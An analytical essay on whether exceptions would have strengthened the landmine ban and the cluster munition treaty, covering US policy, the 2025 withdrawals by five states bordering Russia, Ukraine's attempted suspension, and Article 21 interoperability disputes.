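Human Rights Watch wrote because Gator mines had apparently been found in Iran. In late March, images from a village near Shiraz, about two kilometres from the entrance to an underground missile base, showed what looked like American anti-tank mines. Iranian media reported deaths. US Central Command declined to say whether its forces had dropped the mines, though the United States is the only country in that war known to have Gator mines.

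The images show no anti-personnel mines, so the United States may still not have used any since 2002. But Gator bombs usually carry both anti-personnel and anti-tank mines, and versions with only anti-tank mines are known mainly from tests. The December memo had already lifted the American restriction on anti-personnel mines when Altman and colleagues wrote that it was still in force.

### Would an exception for Korea have worked?

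An exception for Korea alone would probably not have brought in the United States in 1997. Clinton said he "could never agree" to go without effective anti-tank weapons, and he wanted those for deserts in the Middle East as much as for Korea. Meeting all the US demands might have won his signature, but ratification would still have needed two-thirds of the Senate, which in 1999 rejected the nuclear test ban treaty that Clinton had signed.

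The nine-year delay would have run out in 2006, when the Pentagon had no full replacement for its mines and the president no longer wanted to join. The United States would then have had to ask for more time, withdraw or violate the treaty. A temporary exception helps only if the state is ready to comply when it expires.

By 2014, American policy had come to match the treaty almost everywhere except Korea. If the convention had allowed an exception for Korea, the Obama administration could have joined without changing its military plans, provided the Senate agreed.

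South Korea never joined the treaty, and FCNL lists it among the four countries actively producing or developing anti-personnel mines. An exception for the peninsula would have covered only one of many US commitments, but it would have covered all of South Korea and exempted nearly everything the country does with mines. Its army could have gone on laying, storing and making them. Joining would have committed South Korea to little beyond not exporting mines, and it had already stopped exporting them.

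South Korean forces have also taken over the minefields that American troops once laid in Korea, so the United States could give up its own mines there without removing those defences. It would still need permission to fight beside an ally that uses mines, but that requires an interoperability clause rather than a theatre exception.

Reasonable evidence suggests that other governments would have claimed exceptions too. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, asked for more time to destroy its stock and then stayed out of the treaty until 2012. Angola signed in 1997 but kept laying mines in its civil war before ratifying in 2002. Its government could have argued that an army already at war needed mines more urgently than one guarding a quiet border. But two-thirds of the delegations would have had to approve each exception, so one for Korea would not necessarily have led to many more.

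According to FCNL, the treaty has led to the destruction of more than 53 million mines. American membership could have added at most about three million to that total, the number the United States still holds, and fewer if it had kept some for Korea. By this rough arithmetic, an exception would have cancelled the entire gain if it had led other parties to keep just 6 per cent of the mines they destroyed. The estimate counts only mines and leaves out any influence that American membership might have had on other states, but it supports the majority's caution.

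### Restraint without membership

Campaigners can point to the American record as evidence that an absolute ban influences states outside it. The United States fought long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq but laid only one anti-personnel mine. Presidents of both parties funded mine clearance, and the Obama and Biden administrations presented their policies as steps towards the treaty. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American officials contrasted their own policy with Russia's use of mines, which would have made little sense if mines carried no stigma.

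But much of the restraint began before the treaty existed. The export halt dates from 1992, and Clinton ordered an end to most persistent mines in 1996. Some American officers also doubted the weapon's value. FCNL's *Issue Brief US Policy Landmines* (2021) quotes Alfred Gray, a former head of the Marine Corps, who said in 1995 that he knew of no case in Korea, Vietnam or the Gulf where American mines had truly channelled the enemy. The Government Accountability Office later found that the Pentagon had no data showing that its mines had affected Iraqi forces in 1991. These doubts weaken Clinton's case for Korea and mean that the United States lost little by giving up mines. After 2001 it fought mostly insurgents, against whom minefields would have been of limited use and would have endangered its own patrols.

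The war in Ukraine was a harder test of the stigma against mines because it had long front lines and massed infantry attacks. The Biden administration set aside its landmine policy there within three years of announcing it. Stigma seems to have restrained the United States when it had little need for mines, but much less when an ally was losing ground.

Those who wanted a compromise at Oslo can argue that a treaty obligation would have mattered here. Trump ended the Korea-only policy twice with internal directives, and the second became public only when the press reported it. A party to the convention must give every other party six months' notice and a full explanation before withdrawing. That might have delayed the change or made it more embarrassing, but it would not necessarily have prevented it, since five European parties have recently withdrawn this way. MAG, a British mine-clearance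 charity, reports in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* that the convention still had 162 parties in November 2026.

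## Did a ban without exceptions push states out of the landmine treaty?

No state left the landmine convention in its first 26 years. Then, in the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal, and Ukraine, while at war, declared that it was suspending the treaty. All six border Russia, and the treaty made no exception for threatened borders. Their decisions may therefore be a delayed effect of refusing exceptions at Oslo. It is also possible that governments afraid of Russia wanted mines and would have abandoned any rule that restricted them.

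### The record before the withdrawals

The convention had 164 parties at the start of 2022. According to *Landmine Monitor 2025*, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 94 parties have finished destroying their stockpiles, which held more than 55 million mines in total. Only Greece and Ukraine still hold stocks past their destruction deadlines, which were March 2008 and June 2010 respectively.

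Two states out of 96 being late to destroy their stockpiled mines is a good record, but one of them, Ukraine, had a very large stock. It reported 6.4 million mines in 2006, when the treaty took effect for it, and still had 3.4 million in 2020, equal to about 6 per cent of all the mines that parties have destroyed.

Clearance has gone more slowly. In 1999, 99 states had mined land, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), and by 2024 ICBL counted 57 states and other areas. In March 2026, Croatia became the 32nd party to clear all its known minefields. Only five parties finished between 2014 and late 2025, and 26 of those still at work had been clearing for 20 years or more. In 2025, deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

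Compliance with the ban on using mines is harder to judge because the convention has no permanent inspection body. Parties report on themselves, and the Campaign's researchers compare those reports with public sources. Parties sometimes broke the ban before 2022. Yemen, for example, admitted that its forces laid mines in 2011. Still, most known failures were missed deadlines, and the convention clearly changed which weapons many armies owned.

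### Five withdrawals

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April, saying that Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted to be able to prepare for changes in its security.

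| State | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect | Stated plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acquire a new stock |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acquire a new stock |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acquire a new stock and start production |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Restart production |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Restart production |

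Some of these countries' armed forces had recently advised that they could manage without mines. The Finnish Defence Forces said in 2022 that they did not see anti-personnel mines as a critical capability. Latvia's armed forces opposed withdrawal in January 2024, when their commander said that more efficient weapons existed and that guarding minefields around the clock would take a lot of troops. As late as December 2024, Estonia's military commander told a parliamentary committee that the country did not need to leave the treaty to defend itself.

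Russia had already invaded Ukraine when all three armies gave this advice, so the invasion alone does not explain the decision. Military advice can change, and governments may weigh risks differently from generals. In October 2024, Finland joined the other Nordic countries in urging every state to join the treaty. It completed a review in March 2025 but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot easily tell what had changed.

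Newdick (2026) reports in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* that Finland is now moving to restart domestic production and intends to build a million mines. That would roughly replace the stock it destroyed after joining the treaty in 2012, and is almost nine times the number of mines that deminers destroyed worldwide in 2025. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland plan to make millions. Writing for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argues in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* that the Finnish plan endangers civilians and could reverse decades of progress.

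The parties responded mildly to the withdrawals, expressing "regret" and calling them a setback at their annual meeting in December 2025. New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*).

Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined the treaty since the start of 2025, partly offsetting the five departures. *Landmine Monitor 2026* recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The withdrawals cannot explain that total, because the first took effect four days before the year ended. Just over half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined.

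### How Ukraine tried to suspend the treaty

Ukraine signed the convention in 1999 and became a party in 2006. Because Article 19 bans reservations, Ukraine could not exempt its eastern border when it joined, or reserve a right to use mines against an enemy that used them first. If it had been able to limit its obligations to other parties, as France did under the 1925 gas protocol, it could legally have used mines against Russia, which is not a party.

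Ukraine could not simply withdraw either. It wanted the mines for the war it was fighting, and Article 20 would have kept it in the treaty until that war ended.

On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky nevertheless signed a decree on withdrawal. The government then decided to suspend the treaty instead. Parliament passed a law to do so on 15 July, with 299 of the 334 members present voting in favour. The law took effect on 17 July, and Ukraine notified the United Nations the next day.

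The convention does not mention suspension, so Ukraine relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. That article allows a state to leave or suspend a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances", but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain.

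Ukraine argues that its consent rested on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. It says it could not have foreseen a war with Russia, and accuses Russian leaders of intending to destroy Ukraine as a nation. According to the note accompanying the bill, Ukraine still shared the treaty's aims and would comply again once the threat had passed. In the meantime, suspension would "enable unlimited use of necessary types of weapons".

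### The argument from self-defence

Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, two lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, give the fullest defence of the decision in *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (Lieber Institute, 2025). They point out that Ukrainians watched Russian minefields hold up their own army's offensive, so they are unlikely to believe campaigners who say that mines do not work. They also dispute that giving up mines protects civilians, arguing that if Russian troops advance because Ukraine lacks mines, they will mine the captured land and keep no records.

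This is a serious argument, because Ukraine cannot avoid a war with mines. But its strength depends on how much anti-personnel mines add to the weapons Ukraine may lawfully use. These include anti-vehicle mines, which were a large part of the Russian minefields that stopped Ukrainian armour. Ukraine would also have to live with its own mines after the war, since it would lay them on land it hopes to keep or recover.

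Zavorotko and Plotnikov add that Ukraine warned the other parties in 2016 and 2018 about the problem facing a member attacked by a non-member, and got no response. The complaint seems fair, because the convention gives such a state no relief beyond help with clearing mines and assisting victims, and its members had years to discuss the problem before Ukraine acted alone.

### The legal replies

The most detailed case against the suspension is *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use mines, and mines are mainly used in war. The treaty also bans reservations and, in Article 20, limits withdrawal during war, which both suggest that it does not allow suspension. A right to suspend would make the Article 20 limit meaningless, since any state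 that could not withdraw during a war could suspend instead.

Human Rights Watch and the clinic also argue that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention makes Article 62 inapplicable once hostilities break out. This argument proves less than the others, because Article 73 provides only that the Convention does not prejudge questions that hostilities raise about a treaty. It may remove the legal basis Ukraine chose, but it does not itself make suspension unlawful.

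Robert Kolb, an international lawyer at the University of Geneva, is more open to parts of Ukraine's case in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). He considers the argument that a state entitled to withdraw must also be entitled to suspend, a lesser step. But he says the conditions for withdrawal would then apply to suspension too, so Ukraine's suspension could not take effect until the war ended.

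Kolb then considers the other grounds in the Vienna Convention. Ukraine cannot cite a material breach by Russia to suspend the treaty, since Russia is not a party. Compliance is also not impossible, even if it puts Ukraine at a disadvantage. The remaining ground is a change of circumstances, which no international tribunal has accepted since the Convention took effect in 1980.

Human Rights Watch and the clinic say Ukraine could have foreseen some kind of armed conflict. Kolb thinks this is the wrong test, because Article 62 concerns whether the parties actually foresaw the change. He therefore considers Ukraine's argument possible but very uncertain. It could not have worked immediately in any case, because a state relying on Article 62 must first notify the other parties and give them a chance to object.

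The negotiating history counts against Ukraine even under Kolb's test. The United States asked at Oslo for a right to withdraw if attacked, and the negotiators did not grant it. They had therefore considered an attack on a party and decided that the attacked state should stay bound by the treaty. Ukraine may not have expected this war, but it accepted that rule when it joined.

Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the states that formally objected to Ukraine's announcement that it was suspending the convention, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. Switzerland condemned Russia's invasion and use of mines, but said that the announcement had no legal effect. The meeting of the parties agreed with this position in December 2025, stating that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation". The meeting also called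 on Ukraine, which did not attend, to keep engaging with the treaty.

The meeting's finding makes it harder for another party to claim that suspension is an accepted practice. It has done less to change Ukraine's conduct, because the meeting is not a court and cannot punish anyone. Mine Action Review's *Ukraine*, an assessment by an independent monitoring project, still described Ukraine as using, producing and stockpiling mines in 2026. Ukraine had also not submitted a formal notice of withdrawal as of August.

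### Evidence that Ukraine has used mines

The best evidence of Ukrainian use dates from 2022, three years before the suspension. While Russian forces occupied Izium, rockets scattered small plastic mines in and around the city, near Russian military positions. Human Rights Watch interviewed more than 100 people and linked the mines to at least 11 civilian casualties. A UN commission of inquiry concluded that Ukrainian forces had probably fired rockets carrying mines into the city. Ukraine promised to examine the reports and opened a criminal investigation, but by late 2025 it had not told the other treaty parties the result.

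The mines were of the PFM series, which Ukraine should have destroyed by 2010. Because it missed that deadline, its army still had millions of banned mines when Russia invaded. The delay had previously looked like a problem of money and administration.

Evidence of later use is plentiful but harder to verify. ICBL describes videos and posts by Ukrainian units that appear to show drones dropping mines on Russian trenches. In January 2025 soldiers posted images of American artillery shells that each carry 36 anti-personnel mines. Volunteers raised money to make 10,000 mines with 3D printers. Yet in April 2025 Ukraine stated in its official report to the other parties that it did not produce anti-personnel mines.

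The researchers could not confirm where the drones dropped the mines and call the scale of Ukrainian use unclear. Zavorotko and Plotnikov wrote in October 2025 that there was no information about actual use, which is hard to reconcile with the findings on Izium. *Landmine Monitor 2026* also found that Ukraine had used mines, according to ABC News.

Russia has used far more antipersonnel mines than Ukraine. Its forces have laid or scattered at least 13 types of them since February 2022, including mines that drones dropped in residential areas of Kherson. Russia is not a party, so its use does not violate the convention, but Ukraine's does. Mine Action Review calls Ukraine's violations the most serious in the treaty's history.

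Ukraine was already using mines, so its suspension looks more like an attempt to legalise existing conduct than the start of a new practice. An exception for a state under attack would have made Ukraine's compliance record look much better, but it might not have changed the number of mines on the ground.

### Would a border exception have kept these states in?

Article 20 is the best reason to think the treaty's rigidity mattered. A government cannot withdraw once it is at war, so one that might ever want mines has to leave in peacetime. Finland's prime minister gave essentially this reason, and he and his neighbours could see from Ukraine's situation what happens to a government that waits. A rule designed to keep states in the treaty during wartime may therefore have led these countries to leave sooner.

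Letting states suspend the convention after an attack would not have solved the problem for these five countries. They want mines ready before a war begins, and the convention also bans making and storing them. They would have needed an exception that let them stockpile mines in peacetime and lay them along the border when they saw fit.

As with South Korea, such an exception would cover nearly everything a country like Latvia might want to do with mines. Latvia would still have to report its stock and clear its minefields afterwards, but it would own about as many mines as it would outside the treaty.

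A border exception would also have had drawbacks before 2025. With one, Finland might have joined the treaty much earlier and kept all the mines it ended up destroying.

Other parties would have wanted a border exception too. Thailand and Cambodia fought along their border for four days in July 2025, after mines had injured Thai soldiers there. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines, which Cambodia denied, saying they were old. ICBL cites a British mine expert who judged from photographs that they had been in the ground for at most a few months. If Cambodia did lay them, a border exception open to every party could have made that lawful.

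An exception might also have kept one departure from encouraging the next. Four governments jointly recommended withdrawal, and Finland followed two weeks later. Ukraine then cited the five withdrawals as a precedent, and Zavorotko and Plotnikov call those withdrawals "arguably the last straw". If the five states had stayed in and used an exception, they might have set a less damaging example, although neighbours could have copied that too.

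The threat from Russia explains which states left the landmine treaty, and when, better than the treaty's lack of exceptions does. The rules had not changed since 1999, and no state withdrew until Russia was fighting a major war in Europe. Lithuania also left the cluster munition treaty in 2025, which suggests that its government was giving up limits on its weapons more generally.

But the threat did not make withdrawal inevitable. Norway also borders Russia, yet it stayed in the treaty and objected to Ukraine's suspension. Norway may feel less exposed than Estonia because its border is short and remote. The earlier advice from the Finnish, Latvian and Estonian armed forces is harder to reconcile with the threat as an explanation, since it suggests that their governments had a real choice.

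Fear of Russia probably explains why these governments wanted mines again, and they had to leave the treaty to get them because its ban is absolute. Lebanon's decision to join is weak evidence against the view that no state in a dangerous region will accept such a ban. But Kolb raises the possibility that strict exit rules may discourage other states from joining treaties on the conduct of war, and one new member is not enough to settle that question.

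### What the looser mines protocol has achieved

An older agreement, Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, is a partial test of what a more permissive rule can do. Adopted in 1996, it regulates mines without banning them outright. It prohibits anti-personnel mines that metal detectors cannot find. Armies may lay other long-lived anti-personnel mines by hand if they mark, fence and guard the area. Anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance must self-destruct, at least 90 per cent of them within 30 days, and must have a backup that disables nearly all the rest within 120 days.

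The five withdrawing states stayed in this protocol when they left the ban, so fear of Russia did not drive them out of every treaty that limits their mines. This is only weak evidence that a border exception would have kept them in the ban, because the protocol lets them do most of what they now plan.

Many more of the most militarily important states have joined the protocol than the ban. The protocol's parties include the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea, none of which has joined the Ottawa convention. These states accept some limits on mines that they would not otherwise be under.

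| | Ottawa convention | Amended Protocol II |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | No anti-personnel mines | Limits on types and on how armies use them |
| Large military powers outside the ban | None | United States, Russia, China, India and others |
| Duty to destroy permitted stocks | All except mines kept for training | None |
| Leaving during a war | Delayed until the war ends | Delayed until the war ends |

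However, the protocol has not reduced arsenals as the Ottawa convention has. India's army reportedly began receiving an order of 700,000 new anti-personnel mines in 2021, which the protocol allows as long as they meet its standards. Parties to the Ottawa convention have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The comparison is imperfect because the states that joined only the protocol are the ones that most wanted to keep their mines, and they might have destroyed none under any treaty they were willing to accept.

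A more permissive rule has not ensured compliance either. Russia and Ukraine both belong to the protocol, and its exit rule keeps them bound during the war, just as Article 20 keeps Ukraine bound by the ban. In November 2024, Ukraine and 45 other delegations accused Russia of failing to comply with the convention and its protocols, citing reports of drones dropping mines in populated areas.

Ukraine may also be breaking the protocol's looser rules. One Ukrainian group raising money for printed mines advertised that the mines had no self-destruct mechanism. If soldiers drop such mines from drones, they are probably violating the protocol's rule on scattered mines. Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa convention would not excuse this violation, even if the suspension were valid.

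## What did the exceptions in the cluster munition treaty gain, and at what cost?

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many of these fail to explode on landing and endanger people much as landmines do. Norway began talks on a ban in 2007 outside the UN's usual forums, as Canada had done for landmines, and the negotiators borrowed heavily from the landmine convention. They kept its strict rules on reservations and withdrawal but added an interoperability clause, Article 21, to cover operations with allies that still use the weapon.

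The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in Dublin in May 2008, has two other exceptions. One excludes certain advanced weapons from the definition of a cluster munition, and the other lets parties keep some munitions for training.

### The weapons outside the definition

Article 2 defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Article 2(2)(c) then excludes any weapon that meets all five of these criteria:

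- it contains fewer than ten submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it, for instance when a battery runs down

The best-known weapons that qualify for the treaty's exception are two anti-tank artillery shells, the German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS. Each releases two submunitions, which scan the ground as they fall and fire at any vehicle they detect. The American CBU-105 bomb works in a similar way but doesn't qualify, because it releases 40 warheads that each weigh less than four kilograms. Its maker advertised a failure rate below 1 per cent, but investigators found unexploded warheads in Yemen after a Saudi-led coalition used the bomb there in 2015.

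Some governments had wanted a looser exclusion. Britain hoped to keep the M85, an Israeli-designed submunition with a self-destruct device and a claimed failure rate of about 1 per cent. Researchers who examined Israeli strikes in Lebanon in 2006 put the real rate nearer 10 per cent. Their finding helped to discredit exclusions based on reliability. Outsiders can hardly check a government's claim about reliability, but anyone with access to a shell can count its submunitions and weigh one.

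This exclusion seems to have done little harm. Parties may own and use as many of the excluded shells as they like without reporting them, but the shells are expensive and leave at most a few duds each. They can't cover a wide area cheaply, which was the purpose of the old weapons.

The training exception is smaller still. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026), ten parties had kept munitions for training or research, and the annual reports of six showed no reduction. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a summary of campaigners' latest annual survey, counts only six parties with live munitions. Germany has the most, with 50 munitions and 3,150 submunitions. It destroyed about 63 million submunitions, roughly 20,000 for each one it kept.

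### Article 21, paragraph by paragraph

Article 1 forbids parties to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the convention bans. On its own, this could cause trouble for any army that fights beside the United States. Its officers might help to plan an operation in which American aircraft drop cluster bombs, or its tankers might refuel those aircraft. Article 21, which the International Committee of the Red Cross' *Interoperability and National Legislation* reprints in full, addresses the problem in four paragraphs:

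1. Parties must encourage other states to join.
2. They must tell those states' governments about their obligations, promote the convention's norms and make their "best efforts" to discourage use of cluster munitions.
3. "Notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1", parties, their military personnel and their nationals may engage in "military cooperation and operations" with non-parties that might do things the convention bans.
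4. Paragraph 3 does not authorise a party to develop, produce or acquire cluster munitions, to "itself" stockpile, transfer or use them, or to "expressly request" their use where the choice of munitions is "within its exclusive control".

The dispute is over whether paragraph 3 suspends the ban on assistance during joint operations or only confirms that taking part in such an operation is not in itself assistance.

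Supporters of the broad reading can point to the word "notwithstanding", which normally means that one rule overrides another, and to paragraph 4, which lists what remains banned but does not mention assistance. They can also cite that paragraph's ban on requesting the use of cluster munitions, which applies only when the choice of munitions is within a state's exclusive control. Asking an ally to use cluster munitions is a way of inducing it to do so, which Article 1 already forbids. If Article 1 still applied in full, the drafters would not have needed to add the limit about exclusive control.

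Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2010) argues for the narrow reading and treats the list in paragraph 4 as examples. If the list were complete, a party's troops could choose the targets and carry the munitions to the front, as long as someone else fired them. That would be hard to reconcile with paragraph 2, since a government can't seriously discourage its ally from using a weapon while helping to use it. The narrow reading also fits the convention's purpose, stated in the preamble, of ending the suffering these weapons cause "for all time".

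Neither reading fits the whole article well. The narrow one gives "notwithstanding" little effect, and the broad one makes the duty to discourage use meaningless. Ireland comes closest to reconciling the paragraphs. It holds that Article 21 does not permit deliberate assistance, but that Irish soldiers should not face prosecution for help that is unintended or only remotely connected with an ally's use of the weapon.

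| Act by a party | Broad reading | Red Cross | Human Rights Watch and Harvard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining an operation with a non-party that might use cluster munitions | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Helping to plan an attack that uses them | Allowed | Criticised | Banned |
| Asking an ally to use them when the ally controls the choice | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Letting an ally store them on the party's territory | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
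| Firing them | Banned | Banned | Banned |

### How governments have read it

The United States did not attend the negotiations, but it lobbied the governments that did. The Monitor's *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (2011), published by the campaigners' research arm, counted 57 leaked American cables on the subject from 24 locations. In one, sent to Afghanistan in December 2008, the State Department interpreted "military cooperation and operations" to include moving cluster munitions through a party's territory and storing and using them there. The United States is not a party, so its interpretation carries little legal weight, but its allies had to decide whether to follow it.

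Britain's Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act 2010 gives people a defence if they acted in the course of an international military operation or cooperation. Ministers explained that British troops could not request cluster munitions when the choice of munitions was theirs alone, but could "facilitate" operations in which a partner might use them. In June 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the narrow reading of the treaty could expose British forces to legal challenge. The minister was satisfied that it would not, and added that British forces had worked effectively with all their allies since 2010, including in combat (Hansard's *Cluster Munitions Convention* (2025)).

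Earl Turcotte, who had led Canada's negotiating team, resigned in 2011 over the government's plans for the law implementing the treaty. The first version would have allowed Canadian soldiers to use cluster munitions while on exchange with the forces of a country outside the treaty. Parliament removed that permission, but the 2014 act still lets Canadian personnel direct an operation in which an ally may use cluster munitions, or request their use when Canada does not control the choice of munitions. Australia's 2012 law lets visiting forces store the weapons at Australian bases, although the government said it would not approve any such stockpile.

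These laws do not settle what the convention means, because a legislature can exempt a soldier from prosecution for an act that still puts the state in breach of the treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross nevertheless warned in 2012 that broad legal defences could prolong the use of cluster munitions and make the convention look inconsistent, since governments would renounce a weapon while directly helping others to use it.

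By September 2011, the Monitor had found 17 parties and signatories that basically agreed with the narrow reading and three, Australia, Britain and Canada, that rejected it. It classed another eight as ambiguous. This classification slightly understates opposition to the narrow reading, because the ambiguous group includes the Netherlands, whose ministers had told parliament that paragraph 3 is an exception to Article 1 and prevails over it within the limits of paragraph 4. Many of the 17, such as Ghana, Laos and the Holy See, had little at stake because they seldom fight alongside the United States. Norway's support counts for more because it is a NATO member.

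### American shells in Germany

For years the dispute was mostly theoretical, because American forces hardly used cluster munitions after 2003. A more practical problem was that the United States stored them in several countries that joined the convention, including Norway and Britain. It removed them from both, even though British law could have allowed them to stay. A host government that wants the munitions removed can therefore sometimes achieve this, however it interprets the convention.

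Germany did not press the matter in the same way. In July 2023 President Biden approved the first American shipment of cluster munitions to Ukraine, and Responsible Statecraft, an American online magazine, later counted five such transfers. A year after the first, a US Army spokesperson confirmed to a German broadcaster that some of the artillery shells had travelled from an American base at Miesau, in western Germany, through Germany and Poland to Ukraine. Wareham raised the case with the parties in *Statement on Interpretive Issues at the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, on behalf of the Cluster Munition Coalition, the main campaign group. German law forbids moving cluster munitions into, out of or through the country. German officials replied that they could not confirm that the shells had been there at all.

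On the broad reading, Germany did nothing wrong, because it did not "itself" stockpile or transfer the shells, and helping the United States to arm Ukraine is a form of military cooperation. On the narrow reading, Germany assisted a transfer if it knew about the shipments and allowed them through. The government very likely knew, since the United States had announced the transfers publicly. Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who signed the convention as foreign minister and was by then president, said in July 2023 that Germany should not block the United States.

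The campaigners removed Germany from their list of 35 parties and signatories that considered transit and foreign stockpiles banned. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' draft review, the other parties raised no formal compliance concerns under Article 8 during the five years the review covers.

German cooperation probably made little difference to what Ukraine received, because the United States could have sent shells directly to Poland, which borders Ukraine and has never joined the convention. But Germany, one of the convention's most influential members, weakened the ban on assistance by declining to say whether it covered an ally's shipment across German territory.

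A larger transfer now raises a similar question. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress that it was prepared to let Türkiye pass American-made weapons to Ukraine. They include 2,524 rockets and 47,000 artillery shells, which together hold about 10 million submunitions, according to figures in Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026). That is equal to more than 5 per cent of all the submunitions the convention's parties have destroyed. Neither Türkiye nor Ukraine is a party, but Bulgaria is, and the Bulgarian company VTIC International is helping to handle the deal (Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine buys 70 ATACMS missiles, other US weapons from Turkey*). Article 21(3) mentions a party's "nationals", so Bulgaria could argue that the exception covers the company, but it would have to explain why a commercial sale counts as military cooperation.

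### Which states did Article 21 bring in?

The International Committee of the Red Cross reports that the clause was "critical for a limited number of States" but does not name them. The states that pressed for it in Dublin were mostly American allies, including Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan. Canada said in 2011 that it had accepted the text on the understanding that paragraph 4 fully sets out what is banned in joint operations. In a leaked cable from June 2008, a senior Japanese official assured the Americans that the two countries could continue to conduct operations involving American cluster munitions.

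Britain's decision mattered most. On 28 May 2008 Prime Minister Gordon Brown overruled military objections and agreed to give up all of Britain's cluster munitions. A campaigner who was in Dublin that day, and later sat in the House of Lords, recalled that the announcement "opened the door to other countries following suit". The same day, the conference chair put forward a near-final text that included Article 21. Britain therefore accepted the clause as part of the package, but that doesn't prove Brown would have refused the package without it.

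If Britain, Japan and Canada joined only because of Article 21, the clause achieved a great deal. Britain destroyed about 39 million submunitions, Japan about two million and Canada more than one million, together nearly a quarter of the 179 million that all parties have destroyed. If Germany would also have stayed out without the clause, the share rises to almost three-fifths. Paragraph 4 prevents these countries from using Article 21 to keep any of their own stock. In this respect, Article 21 is a much better exception than a border exception for landmines would have been.

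But the landmine convention gives a reason to doubt that the clause was necessary. It also bans assistance and has no interoperability clause, yet every NATO member except the United States had joined it by the end of 2012. Some of them, including Britain and Canada, addressed joint operations with non-parties through interpretive declarations. Canada declared that taking part in operations with a non-party that used mines would not, by itself, count as assistance. The same governments could have made similar declarations about cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic also point out that parties to the landmine convention have fought beside American troops without breaking it.

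The two cases differ because the American army relied on cluster munitions for much of its rocket and artillery fire but had almost stopped using anti-personnel mines. Its allies were therefore more likely to take part in an operation where someone used cluster munitions than in one where someone used mines, and Washington lobbied them accordingly. A declaration would also have protected them less than a clause in the agreed text.

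Article 21's permission to fight beside the United States did not bring in every ally either. Of the United States' 31 NATO allies, 23 are parties. Estonia, Finland, Greece, Latvia, Poland, Romania and Türkiye never joined, and Lithuania has left. The permission was of limited use to governments that wanted cluster munitions of their own.

The treaty probably needed some exception for joint operations to bring in Britain, Canada and perhaps a few others, but the exception could probably have been narrower. A clause protecting soldiers from liability for merely taking part in such operations, as New Zealand's law does, would have met the concern these governments had raised about landmines. The vaguer text can be read to allow foreign stockpiles and transit, which matter more to the United States than to its allies' soldiers.

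### The weaker agreement that failed in 2011

The large military powers had a chance to accept a much looser rule, which they negotiated under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the framework that produced Amended Protocol II on mines. The draft that reached a conference in Geneva in November 2011 would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. States could have kept newer ones with a failure rate of no more than 1 per cent or with at least one safeguard, such as a self-destruct device. For up to 12 years, they could also have kept using newer munitions that met neither condition.

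American officials estimated that states outside the 2008 convention held 85 to 90 per cent of the world's cluster munitions. They said the protocol would immediately prohibit more than two million American munitions, about a third of the country's stock. That is more than the 1.49 million that all the parties to the convention have since destroyed.

The conference worked by consensus, and 50 states declared that they could not accept the draft. Most were parties to the 2008 convention or had signed it. They argued that a new treaty permitting most modern cluster munitions would give legal cover to a weapon that half the world had just condemned. The safeguards were also weak, since the M85 would have been permitted on the basis of its self-destruct device alone. The munitions covered by the immediate ban were more than 30 years old, so armies were likely to scrap many of them anyway.

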